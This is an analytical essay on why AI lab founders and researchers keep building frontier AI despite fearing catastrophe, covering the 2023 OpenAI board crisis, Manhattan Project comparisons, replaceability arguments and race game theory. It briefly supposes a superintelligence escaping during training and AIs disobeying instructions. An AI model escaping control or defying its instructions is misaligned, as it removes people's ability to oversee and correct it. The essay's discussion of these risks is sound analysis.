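Sutskever, a board member, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He expected the staff to be indifferent. Instead, 738 employees signed a petition threatening to leave unless Altman returned, according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup*. On November 20, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part and threatened to resign unless the board did, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Altman returned the next day.

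The complaints are that Altman kept information from the people responsible for checking him. Someone who wanted more power might do that, but so might a busy executive who thought the board would slow the company down for no good reason, or one who was careless about telling it things. The approvals and the test in India mattered for safety, but none of these incidents shows that Altman wanted personal control over AGI.

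The dispute also briefly gave a rival the chance to gain power. While Altman was out, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about the idea, as Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they distrusted its approach to safety, so they could have seen the merger as a way to make a dangerous project safer. The merger would also have given them control of two of the world's leading AI labs.

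Musk argued in 2017 that his co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. Sutskever wrote in an email that year that he and Brockman disagreed, because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave en masse and defeated a board that had full legal authority. Their threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs.

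### Limits on the founders' control

Altman has repeatedly denied wanting sole control. He testified that OpenAI began partly because its founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", as quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*. In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, he compared the struggle over AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts those who want it. He said the idea of "being the one to control AGI" makes people do crazy things and the solution was to share the technology, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. Musk has said that the ring corrupted Altman. Chris Anderson put this to Altman in an interview at the TED conference and noted that it could plausibly apply to Musk as well, according to *OpenAI #13*.

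Later that month, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power and that AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions alone. His main proposal is to give as many people as possible access to powerful AI. Access would spread many of the benefits, but a person who uses ChatGPT can't decide what OpenAI trains next or stop the company from changing or withdrawing the model. Altman also promises democratic decisions, which would limit OpenAI's power much more, but the essay doesn't describe a procedure that could overrule the company.

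Altman has accepted some limits on his power. He has no direct shares in OpenAI, though he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, and he has no special voting shares that would protect him from a hostile board. But his firing and reinstatement in 2023 weakened the board as a check on him. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left, and he rejoined the board in March 2024. When OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the for-profit company's directors, but almost the same people sat on both boards.

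Anthropic has a trust that can choose a majority of the company's directors, so it could in principle have the founders replaced as managers. That is a stronger limit than Musk offered in 2017, because it doesn't depend on the founders' goodwill. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Hassabis gave up final authority when DeepMind's owners sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google's leaders later refused DeepMind's request for more independence.

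Musk chose to make xAI a for-profit company. He testified that this structure creates "some" safety risk and agreed that xAI has the same problem. He says he opposes converting a charity into a for-profit AI company, but he has never claimed to oppose all for-profit AI companies.

These arrangements are weak evidence of motive. A founder who fears concentrated power should welcome limits, but one who wants power may also accept them to attract cautious recruits and investors, especially if the limits seem unlikely ever to constrain the founder. Better evidence would come from choices in which seeking power and protecting the public require different actions.

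### Why power explains founders better than employees

If a lab wins the race, its founders, its directors or the government get to control superintelligence, not the ordinary engineers who helped. For an engineer who wants personal power, the chance of control in the calculation above is close to zero, so the cutoff is too, and the engineer has almost no reason to accept the added risk. An early OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" when he questioned Musk's plan for AGI, KTVU reports.

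The altruistic version of the calculation does apply to employees. Suppose an engineer raises their company's chance of winning by 0.003 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 0.0005 points. The ratio and the cutoff of 0.86 are the same as for the founder. An engineer who trusts the company's leaders and fears its rivals can have the same reason to race as an altruistic founder. Coxon's description of Anthropic's staff as locked in a race to get there first fits this motive better than a wish for personal power.

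Some employees have unusual influence. A chief scientist helps decide what a company trains, and Carlsmith's work on Claude's character may affect how a widely used AI treats people. Someone could want such a job for its influence, even with no prospect of running the company. Others may hope that working for the company that wins the race to build advanced AI will give them useful connections or a protected place in the world afterward.

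OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees acting together can have more power than the board that oversees their chief executive. They used it to bring back Sam Altman and didn't demand a share of control for themselves. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares when the board fired him.

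## Curiosity, recognition and career

An engineer who already has enough money and will never control a superintelligence may keep building AI because the work is absorbing. The job can also bring respect from colleagues they admire and skills that few other employers can fully use. An engineer can want these rewards and still believe the technology is dangerous. The rewards come every week, and no single week's work seems to bring a catastrophe closer.

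### How the work holds people in place

Hard technical problems seldom have a natural stopping point. Suppose a pretraining researcher thinks of a way to make a model learn more from the same data. A small experiment takes two days and looks promising. A larger one fails, but the failure suggests a fix. The next answer is always a few days away, so the researcher can keep putting off the question of whether to work at a frontier lab at all. Share grants vest on known dates, but curiosity has no comparable endpoint, because each finished model raises questions about the next one.

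The wish to be present at a historic discovery grows stronger as the discovery seems to get closer. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 2029 might miss it by leaving for five years, while one who expects it in 2060 would miss little. Coxon said that many people in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Believing that superintelligence is near makes AI more frightening, but it also makes the field harder to leave. A researcher with this motive could still support a slowdown, because a limit on every lab would postpone the discovery for everyone, whereas resigning alone would mean watching others make it.

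Working with good colleagues is rewarding in itself. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman remembers watching a committee of senior scientists during the Second World War. Each raised a new point, and at the end they chose the best idea without anyone having to repeat an argument. "These were very great men indeed," he says. A frontier AI lab can give a young researcher similar company. Researchers who leave lose that company, and friends who stay may take a resignation on principle as a judgment on them.

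The longer people build a career on one skill, the harder it is to give up. Training very large models takes more computing power than almost any university has, so an expert in pretraining can't fully use that skill outside a few companies. Coxon quit at 27 after three years of such work. A team leader with 15 years' experience would give up more by starting again in another field. But this keeps people in the field more than it keeps them at any one company. VKTR's *A World in Peril* reports that two researchers left Anthropic to "start something new" and that a former Anthropic safety researcher joined OpenAI.

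### Small tasks and the overall result

Many people help build a frontier model, but few of them decide whether to build it. One engineer removes duplicate documents from the training data while another investigates why some chips keep failing. Each can tell when the task is done, and neither task looks like a step toward extinction. Some engineers might calculate that one person adds only a tiny amount to the risk, but others may never consider their contribution because nothing in their daily work prompts them to.

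People also need some emotional distance to keep doing this work. One writer on AI safety complained that others in the field call evidence of rapid AI progress "exciting", when it may mean catastrophe is closer. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that it would be unhealthy to feel the full weight of every advance. Anyone who did would probably burn out quickly. If that is right, the people who remain are calm partly because those who felt that weight have left.

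The explanation that small tasks keep the danger out of view fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic staff talked about their dread in 2023, so they had hardly lost sight of the danger. At OpenAI, many people had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, if Coxon was right. In his resignation note, which Revkin reprints, Coxon asks researchers at the labs whether to "put your head down" because the work is happening anyway. He assumes that they already know about the danger and can choose how much to think about it.

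### Hinton and the appeal of discovery

At a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was doing the research if he believed that. Hinton replied that he could offer the standard defenses, but his real reason was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). The London Review of Books' *T for Transformer* offers a milder reading, that Hinton was suggesting society shouldn't rely on the restraint of individual scientists.

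The New Yorker drew a comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing about whether he was a security risk, Oppenheimer testified that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. The transcript is in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

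Oppenheimer was explaining how objections to the hydrogen bomb had faded. In late 1949 he chaired a committee that advised the government against an all-out effort to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". At the time, the committee had essentially one design in mind, and nobody could be sure it would work. By early 1951 physicists had much better ideas, and Oppenheimer said he could hardly imagine the committee taking the same tone if it had known of them. In its later reports on the weapon, the committee discussed how to proceed with the work and never returned to the moral and political questions.

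Oppenheimer's testimony is weaker evidence for the pull of discovery than his famous phrase suggests. A good design made the hydrogen bomb more interesting to physicists, but it also made it more likely that the Soviet Union could build one. He testified that if the committee had known what was learned later, it would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon from the enemy. He was also answering an allegation that he had kept people from working on the bomb, so he had reason to stress how readily scientists go along with a good idea.

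Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He had stopped by the time he left Google in 2023, according to The New York Times (2023). He said that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He also no longer believed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, as he once had.

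That change limits what his 2015 remark can explain. Hinton told Bostrom then that he expected AI no sooner than 2070, when he would be about 122. He was weighing the pleasure of discovery against a danger he expected to come after his death, mainly misuse by governments. He did not say he would accept a 10% chance of extinction within ten years to satisfy his curiosity.

Hinton's departure is also an uncertain guide to what other researchers would do. He was 75 and left partly because of his age, as Brown reported for MIT's business school. He had worked on neural networks since 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and had since seen the idea succeed and won the Turing Award for it. A 30-year-old would be giving up discoveries and recognition still to come. Hinton had made a sacrifice on principle much earlier, but without giving up his research. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon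 University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most American AI research.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-documented comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on it at Los Alamos with the British team. When he first saw in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, he tried to ignore the idea "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", as quoted in The Independent. He joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

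Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined the bomb project for the same reason he had, and stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, a museum's reprint from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he reports the reasons they gave for staying. The most common was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", a strong urge to find out whether the calculations were right. These scientists thought they should wait until after the test at Alamogordo, New Mexico, to join the debate about using the bomb. Others wanted to wait even longer, because the bomb might end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking an individual stand would harm their careers.

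Physicists who waited for the atomic bomb test before debating the bomb had very little time left, because the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the test on July 16, 1945. An AI researcher who plans to think about the danger once the system works could have even less time. If a superintelligence escaped during training or testing, the catastrophe might coincide with the technical success.

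Rotblat also writes that the scientists who gave him these reasons were a minority, and that most "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, curiosity explains why some troubled scientists stayed, but most of their colleagues felt no conflict, like AI engineers who don't expect a catastrophe.

In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, a collection of quotations, Feynman recalls that he and others started for a good reason, then worked very hard and enjoyed it, and "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop". This was less deliberate than putting off a debate. He later regretted not reconsidering after Germany's defeat, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *Richard Feynman's legacy*. Scientists at Los Alamos could attend weekly discussions of the whole project, as Rotblat did according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan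 Project Spotlight*. Feynman's case therefore suggests that a person can know what a project is for and still stop asking whether to continue.

Rotblat's story is more complicated than his essay suggests. He wrote the essay about 40 years after the events and drew partly on conversations from much later. In March 1944 he heard from the general in charge of the project that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, yet he stayed another nine months. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, describes an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project partly pushed him out. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and the head of the British team wanted to remove people who weren't British to settle a quarrel with the Americans. His wife was also trapped in Poland. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his own papers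 contradict parts of his account. These doubts apply more to his account of why he left than to his list of reasons others stayed, but the evidence for that list is mainly his own word.

### Where the comparison fails

The physicists worked during a world war. Rotblat said in an interview for the National Security Archive that in war "our moral values are thrown overboard", and he thought this probably applied even to Oppenheimer. AI researchers may talk about a race, but they face no emergency comparable to a war in which thousands of soldiers die each day.

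The government also controlled the project and decided how to use the bomb. Staff at a frontier lab work for a private company whose founders could have done something else. They can also speak much more freely. Security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, according to The New York Review of Books, so he said he was worried about his family. Coxon published his reasons the day he resigned, and colleagues could publicly agree with him. A physicist at Los Alamos might have stayed without knowing that anybody else had doubts, an excuse that staff at Anthropic hardly have.

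Few Manhattan Project physicists could expect to get rich from the bomb, so the project is better evidence about curiosity than the AI industry is. It shows that people can stay in troubling work without the prospect of a fortune. At a frontier lab, the most absorbing jobs also come with valuable shares, so it is hard to tell whether the work or the money is keeping someone there.

The physicists were making a weapon for their own side to use on purpose, while many AI researchers fear an accident that would kill everyone, including themselves. That ought to make curiosity a weaker reason for them to continue.

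### What AI researchers say about themselves

Ivan Vendrov (2026), who worked at Anthropic, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that a "fear-greed complex" paralyzed him at the company three years earlier and has since spread across the San Francisco Bay Area. He describes worried people constantly checking their phones amid rumors about huge funding rounds and gossip about who belongs to the inner circle. In his telling, fear mixed with the hope of gain stops people from thinking clearly enough to decide anything, including whether to leave.

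Vendrov puts more weight on recognition than on curiosity. He thinks people at Anthropic want to be seen as good by themselves, one another, thinkers they admire and even history. He says many individuals there sincerely pursue the good, but argues that the company will generally do whatever increases its power as long as it doesn't look bad, or at least looks no worse than Altman. People who judge themselves against a rival can keep their colleagues' respect while the danger grows, provided the rival seems worse.

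This is one former employee's impression, and he left when Anthropic was much smaller. The wish for respect can also restrain a company, and Vendrov acknowledges that Anthropic has made serious sacrifices to live up to its image. The same wish could even lead people to quit if enough colleagues they admired came to think staying was wrong.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in 2026. According to VKTR, he wrote that he had often found, in himself and in the company, how difficult it is to "let our values govern our actions". The remark fits the idea that people stay against their own judgment, but it doesn't explain what made acting on those values difficult. In a later note, *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma says he hadn't expected his letter to spread so widely or to bring invitations from podcasts and news programs. Leaving can also bring recognition, at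 least to someone who has a senior job and says something striking.

Current lab staff seldom mention these motives, and Nolan does not report curiosity among Hubinger and Marks's reasons for building AI. It may matter less to them than the reasons they gave. But few people would want to tell the public that they are risking everyone's lives because the problem is interesting, so the staff's silence is weak evidence either way.

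### Whether these rewards require a frontier lab

People can find hard problems and good colleagues in many parts of science. The DeepMind safety researcher argued that anyone who just wanted enjoyable machine-learning work could find it in many other places. Rotblat left Los Alamos at 36 and later turned to the medical uses of nuclear physics because he wanted to decide for himself how others would apply his work. He stayed in that field for the rest of his academic career.

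For some capabilities researchers, the easiest move would be to a safety team at the same company. They would keep their colleagues, their access to the strongest models and probably their shares, and they would still be there if the company made a historic discovery. Controlling a superintelligence is also an unsolved problem that should be hard enough to interest anyone. Curiosity and the wish for good colleagues therefore don't explain well why a frightened researcher stays in capabilities research when a safety job is available.

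Not every researcher can move into safety work. A lab may have few safety jobs, and an expert in pretraining might have to start as a beginner. Some researchers also most enjoy building a larger model and seeing what it can do, and studying an existing model can't replace that. The part of the work they enjoy is the dangerous part, and only a handful of companies can offer it.

Safety researchers may have a milder form of the same conflict. The writer who complained about the word "exciting" also pointed out that many of them trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and that a pause in AI development could take much of that work away. They would lose less if the pause only banned training stronger models, because they could still study existing ones.

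## The unselfish reasons for staying

A researcher who fears AI could keep building it even with no interest in money, power or recognition. They may believe that someone else would do the same work, that a company which stopped alone would only let a rival take the lead, and that careful people should therefore be among the builders. Joe Benton often heard this reasoning on Anthropic's safety team, which he left in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers at several companies who feel trapped. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

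### How much one resignation slows a lab

Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would do if that person stopped. Suppose a researcher makes a lab's progress 1% faster, and the best available substitute would make it 0.9% faster. If the substitute replaces the researcher, the lab slows by only 0.1%. For a lab about 1,000 days away from superintelligence, that is a delay of one day, compared with ten days if the job stayed empty.

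In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) does similar arithmetic for a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. The person who would otherwise have her job would save nine, so her taking the job saves only one more. He applies the same reasoning to jobs that many people consider harmful. An engineer at a petrochemical company, for example, makes climate change worse only if they cause more emissions than their replacement would. MacAskill is defending people who take such jobs to give away much of their pay, and he doesn't extend the defense to "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing.

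The good the charity worker does is the difference between what she achieves and what her substitute would have achieved. For a capabilities researcher who thinks faster progress is dangerous, that difference is the harm, and it grows with the researcher's talent. Being easy to replace makes quitting less useful, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to take the job. The researcher needs another reason, such as a plan to donate the pay or a belief that the substitute would be less careful.

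Safety researchers also can't argue that a lab would easily replace them with someone just as good and still claim that their own work adds much to safety.

### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the research shouldn't happen but points out, correctly, that somebody else would do it.

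Glover separates this from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice losing one bean, but they all still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, under what he calls the principle of divisibility. By the same principle, one of 10,000 people who build a dangerous AI can't count their share of the harm as zero.

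But the principle doesn't defeat the weapons scientist's excuse. If another bandit would fill any vacancy, the villagers lose just as many beans whether or not a particular bandit takes part. Glover doesn't think it helps to reply, as people often do, by asking what would happen if everyone behaved this way, because a fair version of the question has to include the relevant facts. If every scientist accepted a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take, nothing would change. Versions of the question that ignore how other people will behave can give disastrous advice. For example, a country that disarmed because everyone should disarm might be destroyed by an enemy that kept its weapons.

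Glover thinks the side effects provide better reasons for refusing the job. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere that the other applicants might not do. Refusing on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking hypocritical. Taking the job can also damage the scientist's character. Someone who opposes the research and deliberately works slowly has to deceive their employer constantly, and Glover thinks that dishonesty would be hard to confine to one part of life.

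He concedes that these reasons may not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. Few frontier lab researchers are in that position. Other employers want their skills, many have savings, and colleagues and journalists listen to them.

Side effects can also build on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. Coxon's resignation seems to have started a small one. Benton had left Anthropic before Coxon did and planned to explain his decision at some point, but he wrote about it that week because of Coxon. This is evidence that one resignation can encourage other people to speak, but not that it leads to more resignations, since Benton had already left.

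Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of the essay for students, also warns that if people generally believed a wrong act is acceptable when it makes no difference, they would excuse terrible behavior with bad arguments about how little it mattered. The risk is high at an AI lab, because nobody can compare a researcher who stays with a replacement who was never hired.

### What high pay says about replaceability

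Labs pay their best researchers millions of dollars, which would seem strange if they could easily find someone 90% as good. The huge packages Meta reportedly offered suggest that top researchers are hard to replace and that losing them would slow a lab considerably.

However, a small difference between two researchers can justify a large difference in pay. Suppose that a researcher who makes progress 1% faster is worth $200 million to a lab. A substitute who makes it 0.9% faster is worth $180 million, so the lab could sensibly pay up to $20 million more for the better researcher. MacAskill also points out that morally controversial jobs may have to pay more because fewer people want them. If that explains some of the pay at frontier labs, the labs have fewer substitutes to choose from.

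Looking at only one lab can also make a researcher seem easier to replace than they are. Suppose a star researcher who speeds up lab A by 1% leaves the field. Lab A hires someone from lab B who is almost as good and speeds it up by 0.9%. Lab B fills that vacancy with a newcomer who adds only 0.4%. Lab A has slowed by 0.1% and lab B by 0.5%, so the combined slowdown is six times what lab A's progress alone would suggest. The numbers are invented, but something similar should happen wherever experienced people are scarce. It doesn't happen if the star moves to another frontier lab, because then the industry loses nobody.

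The argument that a researcher who quits will be replaced applies to people who leave one at a time. But when 738 OpenAI employees threatened to resign together in 2023, the company could not have replaced them all.

### When two labs would slow down together

A company can make the same excuse as an individual researcher. If Anthropic stopped training stronger models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could continue. Whether the labs could slow down together depends on how much each would gain by racing while the others held back.

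Suppose two labs must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for each lab, from 0 to 10, with lab A's score first.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 8, 8 | 1, *x* |
| Lab A races | *x*, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both labs would rather slow down together than race each other. Their choices depend on *x*, the value a lab gets from racing alone.

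If *x* is 6, a lab should slow down if it expects its rival to slow down, because 8 is better than 6, and race if it expects its rival to race, because 4 is better than 1. If it is unsure, it should slow down only when it is more than 60% confident that the rival will too. Having more rivals makes this confidence harder to reach. Suppose a lab has four rivals and thinks that a single defector would spoil the agreement. If it is 80% sure of each rival and they decide independently, the chance that all four slow down is only 41%.

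If *x* is 10, each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It would race even if it preferred a joint slowdown and trusted the other lab completely. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and only enforcement can solve it. A penalty for racing of more than two points would make slowing down the better choice against a lab that has slowed down, and a penalty of more than three would make it the better choice even against a lab that is racing. This is the basic case for a binding slowdown, an enforced limit on all competitors at once.

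Good intentions don't guarantee a low value of *x*. An unselfish lab that thinks its rival is reckless or tyrannical can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, like the altruistic founder who races out of distrust.

Benton is optimistic that engineers could build the tools for managing the pace of AI. He thinks political will and legal protection are missing. Companies would need the protection because agreeing to restrain themselves together might break antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors.

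Researchers can also be wrong about whether a rival is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. They warn that if the United States races, it could lose, trigger a war or cause humanity to lose control of AI, and they want it to improve safety on its own and with other countries. If they are right about China, researchers who keep building AI because they believe China will never stop may be helping to push China into racing.

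### How competition reduces safety

In the table above, each lab either races or slows down. Real labs can also choose how many precautions to take while racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice mathematically.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

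A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses:

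*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. A team that cuts precautions improves its chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more competitors, a team is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

The table shows the chance of a disaster when *µ* is 1. At that value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

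| Competition | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams makes all of these races safer. Having fewer teams also helps, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The danger also falls as skill becomes more important (a higher *µ*), because a team then gains less by being reckless.

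The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A team that is far ahead can take every precaution, but one with a narrow lead abandons most of them. Frontier labs probably come close to knowing each other's capabilities, since each can test the others' released models.

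The percentages illustrate how competition works and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues leave out regulators and assume that every team is equally willing to take risks. In *AI races*, a short unpublished paper, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that labs are unlikely to cut safety to the minimum, because every lab has better options than a reckless race. They could choose at random which of them drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

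In the model, founding a lab to make AI safer can raise the risk of disaster, because it adds a team to the race. With maximum enmity, no information and *µ* equal to 1, going from four teams to five raises that risk from 75% to 80%. An engineer who joins an existing lab doesn't add a team, so this objection applies mainly to founders.

### When a careful lab lowers the danger

The safer-hands argument rejects the assumption that all teams are equally willing to take risks. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careful lab builds superintelligence first and 25% if a rival does. If the careful lab has a 30% chance of winning, its presence lowers the overall risk by three percentage points, which is 30% of the ten-point gap. But its presence may also add danger by bringing superintelligence sooner or pushing rivals to cut corners. Taking part lowers the risk only if:

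*w* × (*r* − *c*) > *a*

Here *w* is the careful lab's chance of winning, *r* is the risk if the rival wins, *c* is the risk if the careful lab wins, and *a* is the danger that the careful lab's participation adds. If *a* is more than three points, the careful lab makes the world less safe by participating, even though it is the most careful competitor.

One way a new lab adds to the danger is by encouraging others to imitate it. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that there are still so few labs aiming for AGI that another one makes the goal seem more real and makes other companies and countries afraid of missing out.

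How much safer a careful lab would be also depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. If the problem is so hard that a careful lab could only reduce the risk from 25% to 23%, a 30% chance of that lab winning lowers the overall risk by just 0.6 percentage points. Care helps most when the danger is serious but good engineering can prevent it. Mowshowitz similarly considers Anthropic a great company if its methods can solve the problem and an inadequate one if the problem goes well beyond them. Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for making a vastly more capable AI safe, so he has less reason than a more optimistic colleague to think it matters which lab wins.

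### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, published one of the most detailed defenses of working at a frontier lab, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He is more pessimistic than many people who defend the labs, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knows, which he had spent much of a year writing up, is to get lucky or to have AIs solve the problem for us.

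Carlsmith also rejects the argument that AI's medical and economic benefits justify the current risk. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years. He writes that the "only viable justifications" for trying to build it rely on the possibility that someone else will do so anyway. But he warns that people can misuse this argument too, for example if they really just "want to be part of the action".

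Carlsmith believes that nobody in a wiser and better coordinated world would let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down by itself. According to Carlsmith, some competitors say they will keep going whatever anyone else does, so a lab that stopped on principle wouldn't influence them. This is his reply to the argument that each lab should refuse to race because it should follow the rule it wants every lab to follow.

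He then treats two questions separately: whether Anthropic is good for the world, and whether his own job there would be.

Carlsmith tentatively thinks the good Anthropic is likely to do outweighs its contribution to the AI race. A frontier lab can study dangerous behavior in the strongest models and publish what it finds, show other companies what good safety practice looks like, and push for sensible regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and he feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without it. But he notes that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

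Carlsmith's own job could be worth doing even if he is wrong about the company. By default, he writes, an employee strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But the good done by a person's own work can outweigh that harm. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The average employee's share is 0.0002 points. A safety researcher whose discoveries lower the chance by 0.0005 points would do more good than harm, even at a company that shouldn't exist. Carlsmith gives Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who both work on safety, as examples of people who are right to work at Anthropic.

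He accepts that this kind of calculation may not settle the question, because some moral rules forbid taking part in harm even when the results are good. He leaves that dispute unresolved and relies on a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly.

Carlsmith also answers several narrower objections:

- Most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions for Claude would achieve little. He has some sympathy with this. But he thinks an AI that obeyed flawed instructions could also cause a catastrophe, as King Midas came to grief by getting exactly what he wished for.
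- People who want to restrain AI development might do more from outside the labs. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important, but says that a pause mainly buys time for safety research, which someone has to do. Labs can also help bring about restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger.
- Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's safety researchers, which encourages groupthink and could make people reluctant to criticize it. He accepts this as a real cost and joined anyway, because he thought this particular job was better done there.
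- An employer might restrict what he can say. He agreed beforehand that he would need Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, and he would treat the loss of that freedom as a strong reason to leave.
- His decision might lead people to trust the company too much. He responded by publishing his disagreements with it, including his view that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or helping to cause it.

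Much of this defense depends on how Anthropic would behave under pressure. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone and devote itself to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely. He wishes he were more confident that it would. The company would probably lose the most by leaving when its models were strongest, which may also be when the danger was greatest.

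### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, he writes that "we can raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing how to build AI responsibly. If one lab adopts strict safeguards and still attracts customers, its rivals can no longer say the safeguards are unaffordable, and lawmakers have a working example to copy.

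Amodei believes this works far better from the frontier, so Anthropic has to keep up with the competition it hopes to make safer. Calvin's complaints include heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research and the disclosure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei considers this ordinary business and notes that it came before his call for a slowdown.

Calvin also objected to a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. Taken literally, the comment undermines the idea of a race to the top, because only one lab can be first and every other lab would be unsafe no matter how good an example the leader set.

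### A duty to change the circumstances

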